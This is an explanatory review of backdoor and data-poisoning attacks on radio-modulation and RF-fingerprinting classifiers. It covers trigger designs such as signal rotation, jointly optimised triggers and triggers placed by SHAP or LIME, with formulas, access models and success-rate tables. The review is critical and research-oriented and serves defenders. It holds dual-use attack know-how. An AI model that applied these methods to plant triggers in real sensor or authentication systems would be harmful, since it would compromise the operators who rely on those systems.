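# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on radar and radio-frequency signal classifiers

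## What is a backdoor in a classifier trained on sensor data?

A backdoor is a rule that a machine-learning model learns in training without its owner's knowledge. When a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, the model gives the output an attacker chose. Without the trigger, it behaves almost as it should. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering part of the data the model learns from. This report covers classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The class the attacker wants is the target class. A classifier trained on sensor data might identify the type of a radio signal, the transmitter that sent it, or the kind of vehicle that returned a radar echo.

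Research on backdoors began with photographs and still mostly concerns them. In their review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) report that researchers had extended the attack to text, audio and wireless signals. They also mention that in 2019 the US Army Research Office and IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme to find ways to detect backdoors.

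### What the classifier receives

A sensor classifier works on arrays of numbers, and the kind of array limits what a trigger can be.

A radio receiver records a signal as I/Q samples (in-phase and quadrature), which are pairs of numbers taken at regular instants. Each pair is a point on a plane, where the distance from the centre gives the signal's amplitude and the angle gives its phase. Engineers write the pair as one complex number. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) stack the real and imaginary parts as two layers of one array. Their classifier identifies a signal's modulation, which is how the signal encodes its data. A trigger in such data could be a small rotation of the phase or a change of amplitude at certain instants.

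Radar data needs more processing before it reaches a classifier. One common radar design transmits a chirp, a tone whose frequency rises steadily, and mixes each echo with the outgoing signal. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the mixture contains a beat frequency of 2dS/c, where d is the distance to the object, S is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises and c is the speed of light. If the chirp rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond, an object 10 metres away produces a beat frequency of 2 megahertz. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, therefore turns the echo of one chirp into a range profile, a list of echo strengths at successive distances. A second transform, across many chirps, gives the object's speed, because a moving object slightly shifts the phase of the echo from one chirp to the next.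 Plotting echo strength by distance and speed produces a range-Doppler map. A third transform, across several receiving antennas, gives direction, and plotting echo strength by distance and direction produces a range-angle map.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected from a moving platform, such as an aircraft or satellite, into an image of the ground. The image looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, with stronger echoes appearing brighter. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counts SAR and infrared pictures as image data in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Methods developed on photographs work on these pictures with little change.

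All other sensor data is time series, meaning repeated measurements of a quantity, such as the brightness of one infrared pixel or the height and speed of an object along its path. A trigger in this data could be a brief spike or a faint ripple.

### Why training builds a trigger into the model

A classifier is trained on labelled examples. It uses a large set of adjustable numbers, θ, to assign a probability to every class for each input. A loss function L measures how badly those probabilities fit the label, and training adjusts θ to reduce the total loss. Training does not specify which properties of the input should matter, so using any pattern that predicts the labels lowers the loss, including a pattern that an attacker put in the examples.

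In the simplest attack, the attacker takes some training samples, adds the trigger to them and changes their labels to the target class t. (In a clean-label attack every altered sample keeps its correct label.) Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write what training then minimises as two sums. In slightly simplified notation:

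$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{N_p} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\,t\big)\right]$$

The first sum runs over the N_c clean samples x with their correct labels y. The second runs over the N_p samples that carry the trigger, all labelled t. If the attacker has only contributed data, the victim runs the ordinary training procedure on the merged set and unknowingly minimises both sums together. An attacker who runs the training can also use a loss function designed to make the model learn the backdoor.

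The second sum can strongly influence training even when few samples are poisoned. Suppose 500 of 10,000 training samples are poisoned, and the model has so far learned only the intended task, giving the true class a probability of 99% on every input, with or without the trigger. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class, so each clean sample adds about 0.01 to the loss. Each poisoned sample adds at least 4.6, because its label is now the target class, to which the model gives a probability of at most 1%. The poisoned 5% of the data therefore accounts for about 96% of the total loss, and further training mostly reduces that part. The trigger is the only feature that the 500 poisoned samples share and the other 9,500 lack, so weights that respond to it reduce the second sum and leave the first nearly unchanged.

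Experiments find that networks learn the rule the 500 samples share. A large network could in principle memorise the samples one by one instead, and the trigger would then do nothing on new inputs. Learning the rule is less surprising if a trigger is treated as one more feature of the data, formally no different from a cat's ears, as Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) do in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature.

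Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how strong a trigger an attacker needs when only a small share of the training data is poisoned. They use a model simple enough to solve exactly, in which a single artificial neuron with a squared term separates two classes of normally distributed points. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one class in a fixed direction by a distance α, which is the trigger strength, and relabels those points. If the neuron can draw only a straight boundary, the shift only moves the average of the poisoned points, and the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π to the power −1/2. If the squared term can align with the trigger, the neuron learns to detect it and the exponent becomes −1/4. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many samples therefore needs a trigger ten times stronger in the first case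 but only about three times stronger in the second. Average accuracy on clean points changes only in proportion to π squared, so the poisoning hardly affects it. Tests on three standard image datasets agreed with the theory, but none used radio or radar data, and a single neuron is much simpler than a working classifier. The exponents are therefore better used to explain why small poisoning rates can work than to predict results for a particular sensor.

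### BadNets

*BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) at New York University, reported the experiment that started the field. NIST credits it as the first backdoor poisoning attack, but Gao and colleagues trace an earlier neural-network backdoor to 2013 and note that another group published a similar attack at about the same time as *BadNets*.

The first target was a network that classifies handwritten digits, with 99.5% accuracy when trained on clean data. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. Gu and colleagues ran 90 versions of the single-pixel attack, one for every pair of a source digit and a target digit. Errors on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Poisoning one in ten training images was enough for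 the attack to work. Another variant relabelled every digit as the next one up. In two networks trained with this variant, some filters in the first layer appeared only to recognise the trigger.

They then tested the attack on a detector for US traffic signs, trained on 8,612 images. The triggers were pictures about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. Depending on the trigger, the backdoored detectors classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their overall accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. They also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

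Anyone who checked these models on a clean test set would have accepted them. With the bomb trigger, overall accuracy fell by only three percentage points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Overall accuracy alone would not show the drop in that class, though such a drop is only weak evidence of a backdoor because ordinary retraining also changes per-class accuracy.

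### What a backdoor is not

In the older kind of poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model becomes less accurate on all kinds of input and the owner can no longer use it. Routine accuracy checks usually catch this. A backdoor attack has to avoid a noticeable drop in accuracy, because the victim would then discard the model.

In an evasion attack, the attacker doesn't interfere with training but computes a small change to an input of a finished model, producing an adversarial example that the model gets wrong. The change usually works on one input and depends on the model's weights, whereas an attacker can choose a backdoor's trigger freely and use it on many inputs. Universal adversarial patches are harder to distinguish from backdoors because a single pattern fools a model on almost any input. Gao and colleagues call such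 a patch a "ghost" backdoor, present in the model although nobody put it there. Distinguishing a patch from a true trigger requires a model trained on untouched data, where the patch can still work but the trigger should not.

Jamming acts on the sensor. Han and colleagues describe a jammer as transmitting enough power to drown out the legitimate signal, so the sensor detects nothing, and a spoofer as sending forged signals, so the sensor detects objects that do not exist. Either can defeat a receiver that contains no machine learning. An attacker can also send a backdoor trigger over the air, which can look like jamming or spoofing from outside, but the trigger does not need high power and depends on what the model learned months or years before.

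According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the test data. This is demanding for the attacker, who has to alter the training set and later get the trigger in front of the right sensor at the right moment.

### Five ways in

The kind of access an attacker has to the training process determines what else they can do. The radio and radar experiments assume one or more of five kinds.

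- Contributing data. The victim gathers training samples from several sources and some of them come from the attacker. The victim trains honestly on the mixture. Control over the labels depends on who does the labelling.
- Running outsourced training. The victim hands the job to a contractor or a cloud service and gets back a finished model. Here the attacker controls the data, the labels, the loss function and every setting. Gao and colleagues rate this the easiest position from which to plant a backdoor, and Gu and colleagues assumed it for the digits and the stop signs.
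- Supplying a pre-trained model. The victim downloads a model and retrains part of it for a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The Swedish model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% when the old trigger was present, so a weakened backdoor survived. It could lower accuracy but no longer aimed at a chosen class.
- Taking part in federated training, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. Zhang, Elsayed and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning with Dual Attention for Robust Modulation Classification under Attacks*, propose it for radio classifiers spread over several receivers and warn that a malicious participant can poison the result. Such a participant has complete control over its own inputs, labels and model updates, but holds only a small slice of the data, as Goldblum, Tsipras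 and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. Some schemes encrypt the updates for privacy, and the central server then cannot screen them.
- Shaping the signal before the sensor records it. Salmi and Bogucka push chosen signals into the range where the transmitter's power amplifier distorts them, so the trigger is already in the signal when the receiver stores it. Nobody has to alter the recorded signals afterwards.

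The last item, signal access, is not enough on its own for the attack that Salmi and Bogucka simulate. An adversary with signal access does not have to tamper with recordings, but still has to change labels and train the model.

The list is not exhaustive. Gao and colleagues also describe malicious code in the software libraries that developers use for training, and attacks that flip bits in the memory of a deployed model.

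### Counting successes

Four numbers describe most experiments, and a hypothetical example illustrates them. A victim has 10,000 training samples, 1,000 in each of ten classes. An attacker adds a trigger to 500 samples from the nine non-target classes and relabels them as the target class.

The poisoning rate is the share of training samples the attacker has altered, here 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. Papers use different denominators, so comparing their rates directly can be wrong by a large factor. Guo and colleagues also define a rate within one class. In this example, the target class now has 1,500 samples, 500 of them poisoned, so its rate is 33%. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies and kept the originals, which would make the rate here 500 out of 10,500. In the theory of Seddik and Seddik, π is the share of one of two classes, so a π of 5% means 2.5% of the whole set.

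Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. It means little unless compared with the clean accuracy of a clean model, which has the same design but was trained on the untampered data. If the clean model scores 92.0% and the backdoored one 91.7%, the difference in clean accuracy is too small to reveal the attack.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. If 950 of 1,000 triggered inputs are assigned to that class, the rate is 95%. Guo and colleagues leave out test inputs that already belong to the target class, but *DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, notes that only some papers do so. If those inputs are included and the 1,000 come evenly from ten classes, 100 of them already belong to the target class. A clean model with 92% accuracy that ignored the trigger would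 classify about 92 of those 100 correctly, and they would be counted as successes for the attack.

Even with those inputs removed, the 95% may include triggered inputs that a clean model would also send to the target class. Measuring the backdoor therefore requires giving the same 1,000 triggered inputs to the clean model. Suppose the poisoned model sends 950 of them to the target class and the clean model sends 20. Poisoning then accounts for the difference of 930, and the backdoor is real and strong. If the clean model sends 600, poisoning accounts for 350, and the trigger would cause most of the misclassifications without it. If the clean model sends 940, poisoning has almost no effect. The attacker has then found a pattern that fools a clean model, which is an evasion attack and didn't require poisoning.

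The second and third cases do happen. Khaddaj and colleagues describe natural backdoors in untouched data: adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make an ordinary model classify it as "tennis ball". In the model of Seddik and Seddik, the success rate without any poisoning is exactly Φ(−S − αTρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, S measures how well separated the classes are, αT is the size of the trigger relative to the noise, and ρ measures how far the trigger points along the line between the classes. When ρ = 0, the formula gives the clean model's error rate, so a two-class model with 90% accuracy already assigns 10% of triggered inputs to the target class. When ρ is negative, the trigger pushes inputs towards the target class, and a strong enough trigger succeeds almost every time. The stickers in *BadNets* had a milder effect of this kind. In a version of the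 attack that aimed at any wrong answer, the yellow square alone cut the clean detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored detector's accuracy fell to 1.3%, so the poisoning caused most of the drop.

Radio data gives extra reason for the check, because a trigger that amounts to added noise or distortion may push signals towards whichever class a clean model tends to choose when reception is poor. That class could be the attacker's target, by luck or by design. The simulation by Salmi and Bogucka is close to the invented case, with 10,000 radio symbols, 5% of them poisoned, 1,000 triggered test symbols and a success rate of about 95%. Their three measures are the attack success rate and the clean accuracy of the honest and the backdoored model. None counts how many triggered signals the honest model sends to the target class. That number is probably small, because the 95% applies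 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels, where the signal has about six times the power of the noise, but these measures cannot confirm it.

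## How have backdoors been planted in classifiers of radio modulation?

A digital transmitter encodes bits by moving its signal between fixed points on the I/Q plane, which together make up the modulation's constellation. 8PSK has eight points evenly spaced around a circle, so the phase carries all the data. QAM16 has sixteen points in a four-by-four grid and uses amplitude as well. Huang, Liu and Wang (2023) point out in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* that armed forces need to identify the modulation of an unknown signal when they jam or imitate it. Radios that switch between modulations can use the same information.

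### Rotating the signal

In *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019) described the first backdoor attack on a modulation classifier. The attacker can change the training data but has no access to the model. In their scenario, a receiver uses modulation as a crude password and accepts only one type of signal. The attacker sends another type and wants the classifier to mistake it for the accepted one.

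The trigger is a rotation of the whole signal by an angle θ. Each sample (I, Q) becomes

$$I' = I\cos\theta + Q\sin\theta,\qquad Q' = -I\sin\theta + Q\cos\theta$$

Every point moves around the centre by the same angle and stays at the same distance from it. This changes the constellation's orientation but not the signal's power or the phase differences between successive samples. For example, if a QAM16 grid with coordinates ±1 and ±3 is rotated clockwise by 20 degrees, the point (3, 1) moves to about (3.16, −0.09), roughly halfway between two points of the original grid. A rotation of 90 degrees would be useless as a trigger, because it puts the grid back on top of itself.

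The attacker plants the backdoor by rotating some training signals from other classes and relabeling them as the target class. Transmitting a signal with the same rotation then triggers the backdoor and takes no extra power. Because every sample is rotated by the same angle, the attacker doesn't need to know where the receiver starts cutting the stream into inputs.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used a public dataset of eleven modulations, with 1,000 signals of each type at each of 20 noise levels. Each signal is 128 I/Q samples long. The signal-to-noise ratio runs from −20 decibels, where the noise is 100 times as powerful as the signal, to 18 decibels, where the signal is about 63 times as powerful as the noise. The test they report used only two of the modulations. They rotated QAM16 signals, labelled them 8PSK and trained a convolutional network to tell the two types apart, using 80% of the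 data for training and averaging over 50 repetitions. With 100 poisoned signals, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at every noise level. With 400 poisoned signals, accuracy on clean signals stayed very close to that of a classifier without a backdoor.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu describe the 100 poisoned signals as 10% of all samples, which is correct only if "all" means the 1,000 signals of one modulation at one noise level. The two modulations together have 1,600 training signals at each noise level, and the poisoned signals are about 6% of those.

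The trigger's nine-in-ten success rate at −20 decibels is surprising, because a classifier can barely distinguish QAM16 from 8PSK at that noise level, let alone a rotated QAM16 grid from an unrotated one. The label counts may explain it. If the 100 rotated signals replace their originals, the training set has 900 signals labelled 8PSK and 700 labelled QAM16. A classifier that cannot separate the two does best by labelling every signal 8PSK. Its attack success rate would then be 100% and its clean accuracy 50%, the same accuracy as guessing without an attack. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu measure the attack success rate and the clean accuracy of the clean and poisoned models, and those numbers would look the same in this case as for a working backdoor. This explanation does not apply at high signal-to-noise ratios, where an ordinary classifier can separate the two modulations, so the results there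 are much better evidence that the network learned the trigger.

Transmitting a rotation is also difficult because, unless the transmitter's and receiver's oscillators are synchronised, the constellation arrives turned by an additional angle that the attacker did not choose. If that angle is equally likely to take any value, a signal rotated by an extra 20 degrees has the same statistics as one without the extra rotation, and no classifier could learn the difference. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu write that the attacker does not need to know the channel, and Salmi and Bogucka cite that paper as showing that a fading channel leaves triggers unaffected. For a rotation, this can be true only if the angle added in transmission stays fairly stable between training and attack.

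Salmi and Bogucka also reran the rotation attack as a comparison for their own power-amplifier trigger. Their classifier chose among eleven modulations for OFDM signals, which split data across many narrow frequency channels and send it in blocks called symbols. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels, the rotation attack succeeded about 95% of the time once 12% of the symbols were poisoned. With only 5% poisoned, the success rate fell below 80% at low signal-to-noise ratios. This drop is more believable than a success rate that holds at every noise level, since noise should make a small rotation harder to recognise.

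### Optimising the trigger and the model together

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu expected the rotation to go unnoticed because noise and channel effects vary so much that people inspecting recordings by hand would often be unable to find a small phase shift. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack on RF Signal Classification*, think an automatic check would find it easily. They write that most receivers can ignore samples that fall far from the expected constellation, and rotation moves the signal's points away from it.

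The strength of this criticism depends on the rotation angle and the noise level. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, noise moves each sample by about a third of the signal's typical amplitude, while a 5-degree rotation moves it by less than a tenth. No single sample would stand out, although averaging over many could still reveal the rotation. At 30 decibels, the noise amplitude is ten times smaller, and the same rotation would be easy to see. Zhao and colleagues support their criticism by citing research on outlier detectors, but they do not run a detector on rotated signals.

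Their alternative is to let training design the trigger. The trigger δ is a short list of I/Q values that the attacker adds to about 10% of the samples in a signal. Zhao and colleagues tried three placements: at the start of the signal, at regular intervals, and at randomly chosen positions. The values begin as random noise with the same variance as the clean signals. Training then adjusts the trigger and the model's weights θ (no longer an angle) in turn. With the symbols used earlier for the basic attack, and Γ(x, δ) for a signal x with the trigger added, the two objectives are

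$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{j=1}^{N_c} L\big(f_\theta(x_j),y_j\big)+\sum_{k=1}^{N_p}\Big[\alpha\,L\big(f_\theta(\Gamma(x_k,\delta)),t\big)+\beta\,M_k\Big]$$

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{N_p}\Big[\alpha\,L\big(f_\theta(\Gamma(x_k,\delta)),t\big)+\beta\,M_k\Big]$$

M_k is the mean squared difference between signal k with and without the trigger, after rescaling. The weights α and β balance attack success against keeping the trigger small. Zhao and colleagues set them to 0.3 and 0.2 for modulation classification. Each round of training first adjusts the trigger so that the current model more readily assigns signals carrying it to the target class t. The model then learns to respond to the new trigger while keeping its accuracy on clean signals. M_k does not depend on the model's weights, so it only affects the trigger, keeping it small.

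The modulation data contained 98,304 signals of 24 types, each 1,024 samples long, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training signals and repeated the attack with every class as the target. The average success rate was 100% for all three placements. The poisoned models' accuracy on clean signals was 92.1% to 92.5%, compared with 92.5% for a model trained without poisoned data.

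They ran the same attack on RF fingerprinting, which identifies a transmitter by small imperfections in its hardware. The data came from 16 radios of the same model, all two feet from the receiver. Success rates ranged from 99.28% to 99.61%, and clean accuracy ranged from 97.66% to 98.56%, compared with 98.19% for the clean model. The paper's headline figures, an average success rate above 99.2% and a fall in clean accuracy of less than 0.6%, therefore reflect the weakest results on fingerprinting. The attack did slightly better on modulation by both measures.

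Zhao and colleagues found that the success rate was already high and stable at 4% poisoning, so 10% was not needed. In the journal version, *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) still had high success at 1.4%. A shorter trigger also worked, altering only 6% of the samples in each signal (about 60 out of 1,024, or 8 out of 128).

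Zhao and colleagues measure how stealthy a trigger is by dividing the energy of the change by the energy of the signal. They count anything below 1 as stealthy, which is a generous limit, because at 1 the trigger has as much energy as the signal. The penalty M_k lowered the score of their modulation triggers from between 0.8 and 0.9 to about 0.012. But the score averages over the whole signal, and the trigger alters only a tenth of it, so a score of 0.012 means that each altered sample moves by about a third of the signal's typical amplitude. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, noise moves a sample by only about 3% of that amplitude. A check of individual samples might therefore find the trigger more easily than the average suggests, although a large constellation has many places where a displaced point would look normal.

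Like Salmi and Bogucka, Zhao and colleagues do not report how often a clean model assigns triggered signals to the target class. That rate matters more here because the attacker computes δ by following the model's gradient towards the target class, much as in an evasion attack.

The attack also assumes a great deal of access. The attacker works for the company that runs the victim's outsourced training, and so controls all of it. To use the backdoor, the attacker needs malware on the victim's receiver that adds the trigger to incoming samples. Adding it there avoids the channel's effects and puts every value in exactly the right position, which a distant transmitter would struggle to do. Someone with that much control over a receiver could often replace the signal or change the classifier's output instead. A backdoor would still have some use, since the malware would need to make only small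 changes, leaving an almost normal signal for the rest of the software. But the near-perfect success rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work for someone who can only supply training data and transmit.

### Noise, random vectors and generated triggers

Other researchers also added a trigger and changed the label, but they varied the trigger. In *Random Location Poisoning Backdoor Attack against Automatic Modulation Classification in Wireless Networks*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used weak Gaussian noise. According to Salmi and Bogucka, the noise changes the amplitude of I/Q samples at random positions. Unlike a rotation, which changes the entire signal, this trigger leaves most samples unchanged and has no fixed position where a defender could look for it. Its weakness is that receivers pick up Gaussian noise even without an attack, so a noisy channel can hide the trigger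 from the classifier as well as from a defender.

Vavilapalli, Baishya and colleagues (2024), in *Input Agnostic Trojan Attack for Deep Learning-based Wireless Signal Classification*, built the trigger from two random vectors, one for the I values and one for the Q values. They made the vectors perpendicular with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from the second vector its component along the first. The trigger is "input agnostic" because it does not depend on the signal that carries it, so the attacker can prepare it once and add it to any signal, without the joint training that Zhao and colleagues need.

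In *AT-GAN*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) made a new trigger for every signal. They argue that a static trigger is easy to detect because its pattern repeats and the change is large. Their method trains three networks together. A generator produces a trigger to suit each signal, a discriminator keeps the change small, and the modulation classifier learns from the poisoned signals. On two benchmark datasets, the attack succeeded more often than existing backdoor attacks and detectors caught it less often. However, it takes more work, because the attacker has to train the classifier or a surrogate model (a stand-in for the victim's) alongside the generator. The attacker must also know each signal before computing its trigger, which is easy when transmitting their own signal but hard when interfering with someone else's.

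All of these are dirty-label attacks, in which the altered samples also get false labels. By contrast, Huang, Liu and Wang's hidden triggers and another group's wavelet-based trigger leave the labels correct.

*On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) describes a more recent attack that uses SHAP, a method for explaining a model's outputs, to choose where to put the trigger. The attacker divides each OFDM symbol into windows of 32 or 64 samples. SHAP estimates how much each window contributes to the target class by swapping windows for ones taken from other signals and recording how the model's output changes. The attacker then adds the trigger to the window with the largest average effect before transmission. The trigger combines a typical window of the target class with the main direction in which such windows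 vary, at a level 15 to 24 decibels below the signal in that window.

Salmi and Bogucka describe an attacker who has the training data but knows nothing about the model. Since SHAP needs a model's outputs, this attacker would have to train a surrogate model. In their simulation, the success rate was similar for three network designs, which suggests that the surrogate does not have to match the victim's model closely. The trigger imitates the target class, so even a clean model might assign some triggered signals to that class, but they do not measure how many.

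### Comparing the numbers

The only tests here that run several of these triggers under the same conditions are in Salmi and Bogucka's two papers. The table lists the main results, including those reruns, which did not cover Xu and colleagues' attack.

| Trigger | Experiment | Classes | Attacker's access | What was poisoned | Signal-to-noise ratio | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Davaslioglu and Sagduyu | 2 | Training data | 100 signals | −20 to 18 dB | Above 90% |
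| Rotation | Salmi and Bogucka, amplifier paper | 11 | Training data | 12% of symbols | 8 dB | About 95% |
| Random vectors | Salmi and Bogucka, amplifier paper | 11 | Training data and model | 15% of symbols | 8 dB | About 95% |
| Jointly optimised | Zhao and colleagues | 24 | All of training, plus the receiver | 10% of signals | 30 dB | 100% |
| Random-location noise | Salmi and Bogucka, SHAP paper | 11 | Training data and model | 4% of samples within a signal | −16 dB; 16 dB | 22.7%; 73.6% |
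| Random vectors | Salmi and Bogucka, SHAP paper | 11 | Training data and model | 4% of samples within a signal | −16 dB; 16 dB | 41.4%; 80.5% |
| Placed using SHAP | Salmi and Bogucka, SHAP paper | 11 | Training data, before transmission | 4% of samples within a signal | −16 dB; 16 dB | 68.7%; 80.3% |

The poisoning rates are not directly comparable. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's 10% is 100 signals, whereas Zhao and colleagues' 10% is nearly 7,900 and the 1.4% that Tang and colleagues reached is about 1,100. In the SHAP paper, Salmi and Bogucka's 4% is the share of samples that the trigger alters within one signal (20 out of 512). They define a separate rate for the share of symbols poisoned but do not give its value for the comparison. Their 4% therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with Zhao and colleagues' 4%, which is a share of training signals.

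The random-vector trigger's success rate varied considerably with the experimental set-up. At 8 decibels, it succeeded about 95% of the time in the amplifier paper and 78.2% of the time in the SHAP paper, although the same two researchers ran both simulations. The signals, the channel and the amount of poisoning differed between the papers, but the trigger was no weaker in the SHAP paper.

Noise also makes the comparison harder. Zhao and colleagues tested at 30 decibels, where the signal has a thousand times the power of the noise, so their 100% result does not establish whether the trigger would work over a poor link. The comparison within the SHAP paper is fairer, and there the random-location trigger lost the most as noise increased. The SHAP-placed trigger was far ahead at −16 decibels but only level with the random vectors at 16 decibels, so its advantage is resistance to noise. This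 result needs some caution, because Salmi and Bogucka were comparing their own attack with other people's and had more reason to tune their own.

The results for the rotation and the SHAP-placed trigger are the most relevant to an attacker who can only alter training data and then transmit, but they are weaker than the 100% of Zhao and colleagues. With eleven classes, the rotation needed 12% of the symbols to reach 95% at 8 decibels. The SHAP-placed trigger reached at most about 80% against the convolutional network at the four noise levels compared.

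## Can a backdoor make one transmitter pass for another?

RF fingerprinting works because no two transmitters have exactly the same hardware, even when they are the same model. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, write the received signal as

$$r(t) = f(s(t)) * h(t) + n(t)$$

Here s(t) is the signal that the protocol prescribes, f is the fingerprint, meaning the distortion from the transmitter's hardware, h(t) describes how the channel delays and weakens the signal, and n(t) is noise. The asterisk stands for convolution, which adds up the delayed copies. An oscillator that runs one part in a million too fast contributes to f by raising the frequency of a 2.4-gigahertz signal by 2.4 kilohertz. Unequal amplification of the I and Q components and distortion in the power amplifier also contribute.

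A network can use the fingerprint to check a device's identity. An impostor can easily copy another device's address in software, but the impostor's radio adds its own imperfections to everything it sends. With a backdoor in the classifier, the impostor would only need to send the trigger instead of imitating the other device's hardware.

The protocol limits what that trigger can look like. Fingerprinting models usually train only on the preamble, according to *Unveiling the Threat* (Tianya Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The preamble is a fixed sequence at the start of each transmission, so s(t) is the same every time and the model cannot identify devices by the data they send. The receiver also uses the preamble to detect each transmission and synchronize with it, so the correct samples are roughly known in advance. A photograph can contain a bright pixel almost anywhere, but arbitrary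 values in a preamble look wrong and may make the receiver miss the transmission. Wi-Fi and LoRa, a long-range protocol for low-power devices, use different preambles, so a trigger that suits one may not suit the other.

### Finding a place for the trigger

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting* (Tianya Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack for someone who can alter part of the training data and its labels but has no other access. The attacker doesn't know the model's design or loss function, or whether the user will convert the signals to another form before training. This is not the group that developed the jointly optimised trigger.

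The attacker first trains a surrogate model, a small convolutional network, on the part of the data they control. Because a fingerprint comes from the device, Tianya Zhao and colleagues expect any network to detect it in the same parts of the signal. If so, the parts that influence the surrogate's predictions should also influence those of the victim's model.

To find those parts, the attacker uses LIME, a method for explaining a model's predictions. Each input has 256 I/Q samples, which the attacker divides into eight segments of 32. LIME makes many copies of a signal with randomly chosen segments set to zero and records the surrogate's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model that gives every segment a weight. A large weight means the surrogate relies on that segment to recognise the device. The attacker averages the weights over all the signals they hold from the target device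 and puts the trigger in the segment with the largest average.

The attacker builds the trigger with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a signal into a few features and rebuild it from them. The attacker runs the target device's signals through the compressing half and averages the results to remove the peculiarities of single recordings, then uses part of this average as the trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to signals in their share of the training data and relabels those signals as the target device's.

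The idea of using explanations this way came from malware detection. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) used SHAP to find features that pushed a classifier towards labelling a file harmless, or features on which it had low confidence. Salmi and Bogucka later based their trigger on the same method. Defenders can use explanation methods too. *What Do You See?* (2020) reports that, in tests on backdoored image classifiers, LIME often outlined the whole trigger exactly.

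### Results on Wi-Fi and LoRa

Tianya Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on three public Wi-Fi datasets: ORACLE (16 software-defined radios of one model), CORES (58 consumer Wi-Fi cards), and WiSig (130 cards). They also tested it on the three datasets combined and on a LoRa dataset they recorded from ten transmitters. They attacked four networks. Three took I/Q samples: a plain multilayer network, a convolutional network, and a recurrent network, which reads the samples in order. The fourth, also convolutional, took spectrograms, which show how a signal's frequencies change over time. In every test, they poisoned 10% of the training set, and the target was the first device in the dataset.

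On the Wi-Fi data, the attack succeeded 97.1% to 100% of the time against the three I/Q networks. The table gives the results for the two convolutional networks. For comparison, it includes a crude trigger in the style of *BadNets*, which puts large values in the first eight samples.

| Wi-Fi dataset | Clean accuracy on I/Q, before and after poisoning | Success on I/Q, LIME-guided trigger | Success on I/Q, crude trigger | Success on spectrograms, LIME-guided trigger |
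|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 93.9%, 87.6% | 97.9% | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| WiSig | 96.7%, 94.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
| CORES | 99.5%, 99.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.97% |
| All three merged | 90.5%, 90.8% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 93.3% |

The crude trigger worked about as well as the LIME-guided one, so the surrogate, LIME and the autoencoder added almost nothing to the success rate, but they made the trigger smaller and harder to detect, and usually preserved slightly more clean accuracy. Of the triggers tested, only Gaussian noise imitating a noisy channel did much worse. Its success rate against the recurrent network ranged from 16% to 75%, but rose to at least 96% when Tianya Zhao and colleagues put noise in the segment that LIME had chosen. Almost any compact trigger seems to work with 10% of the data poisoned, and a test at 1% might have shown which ones work better.

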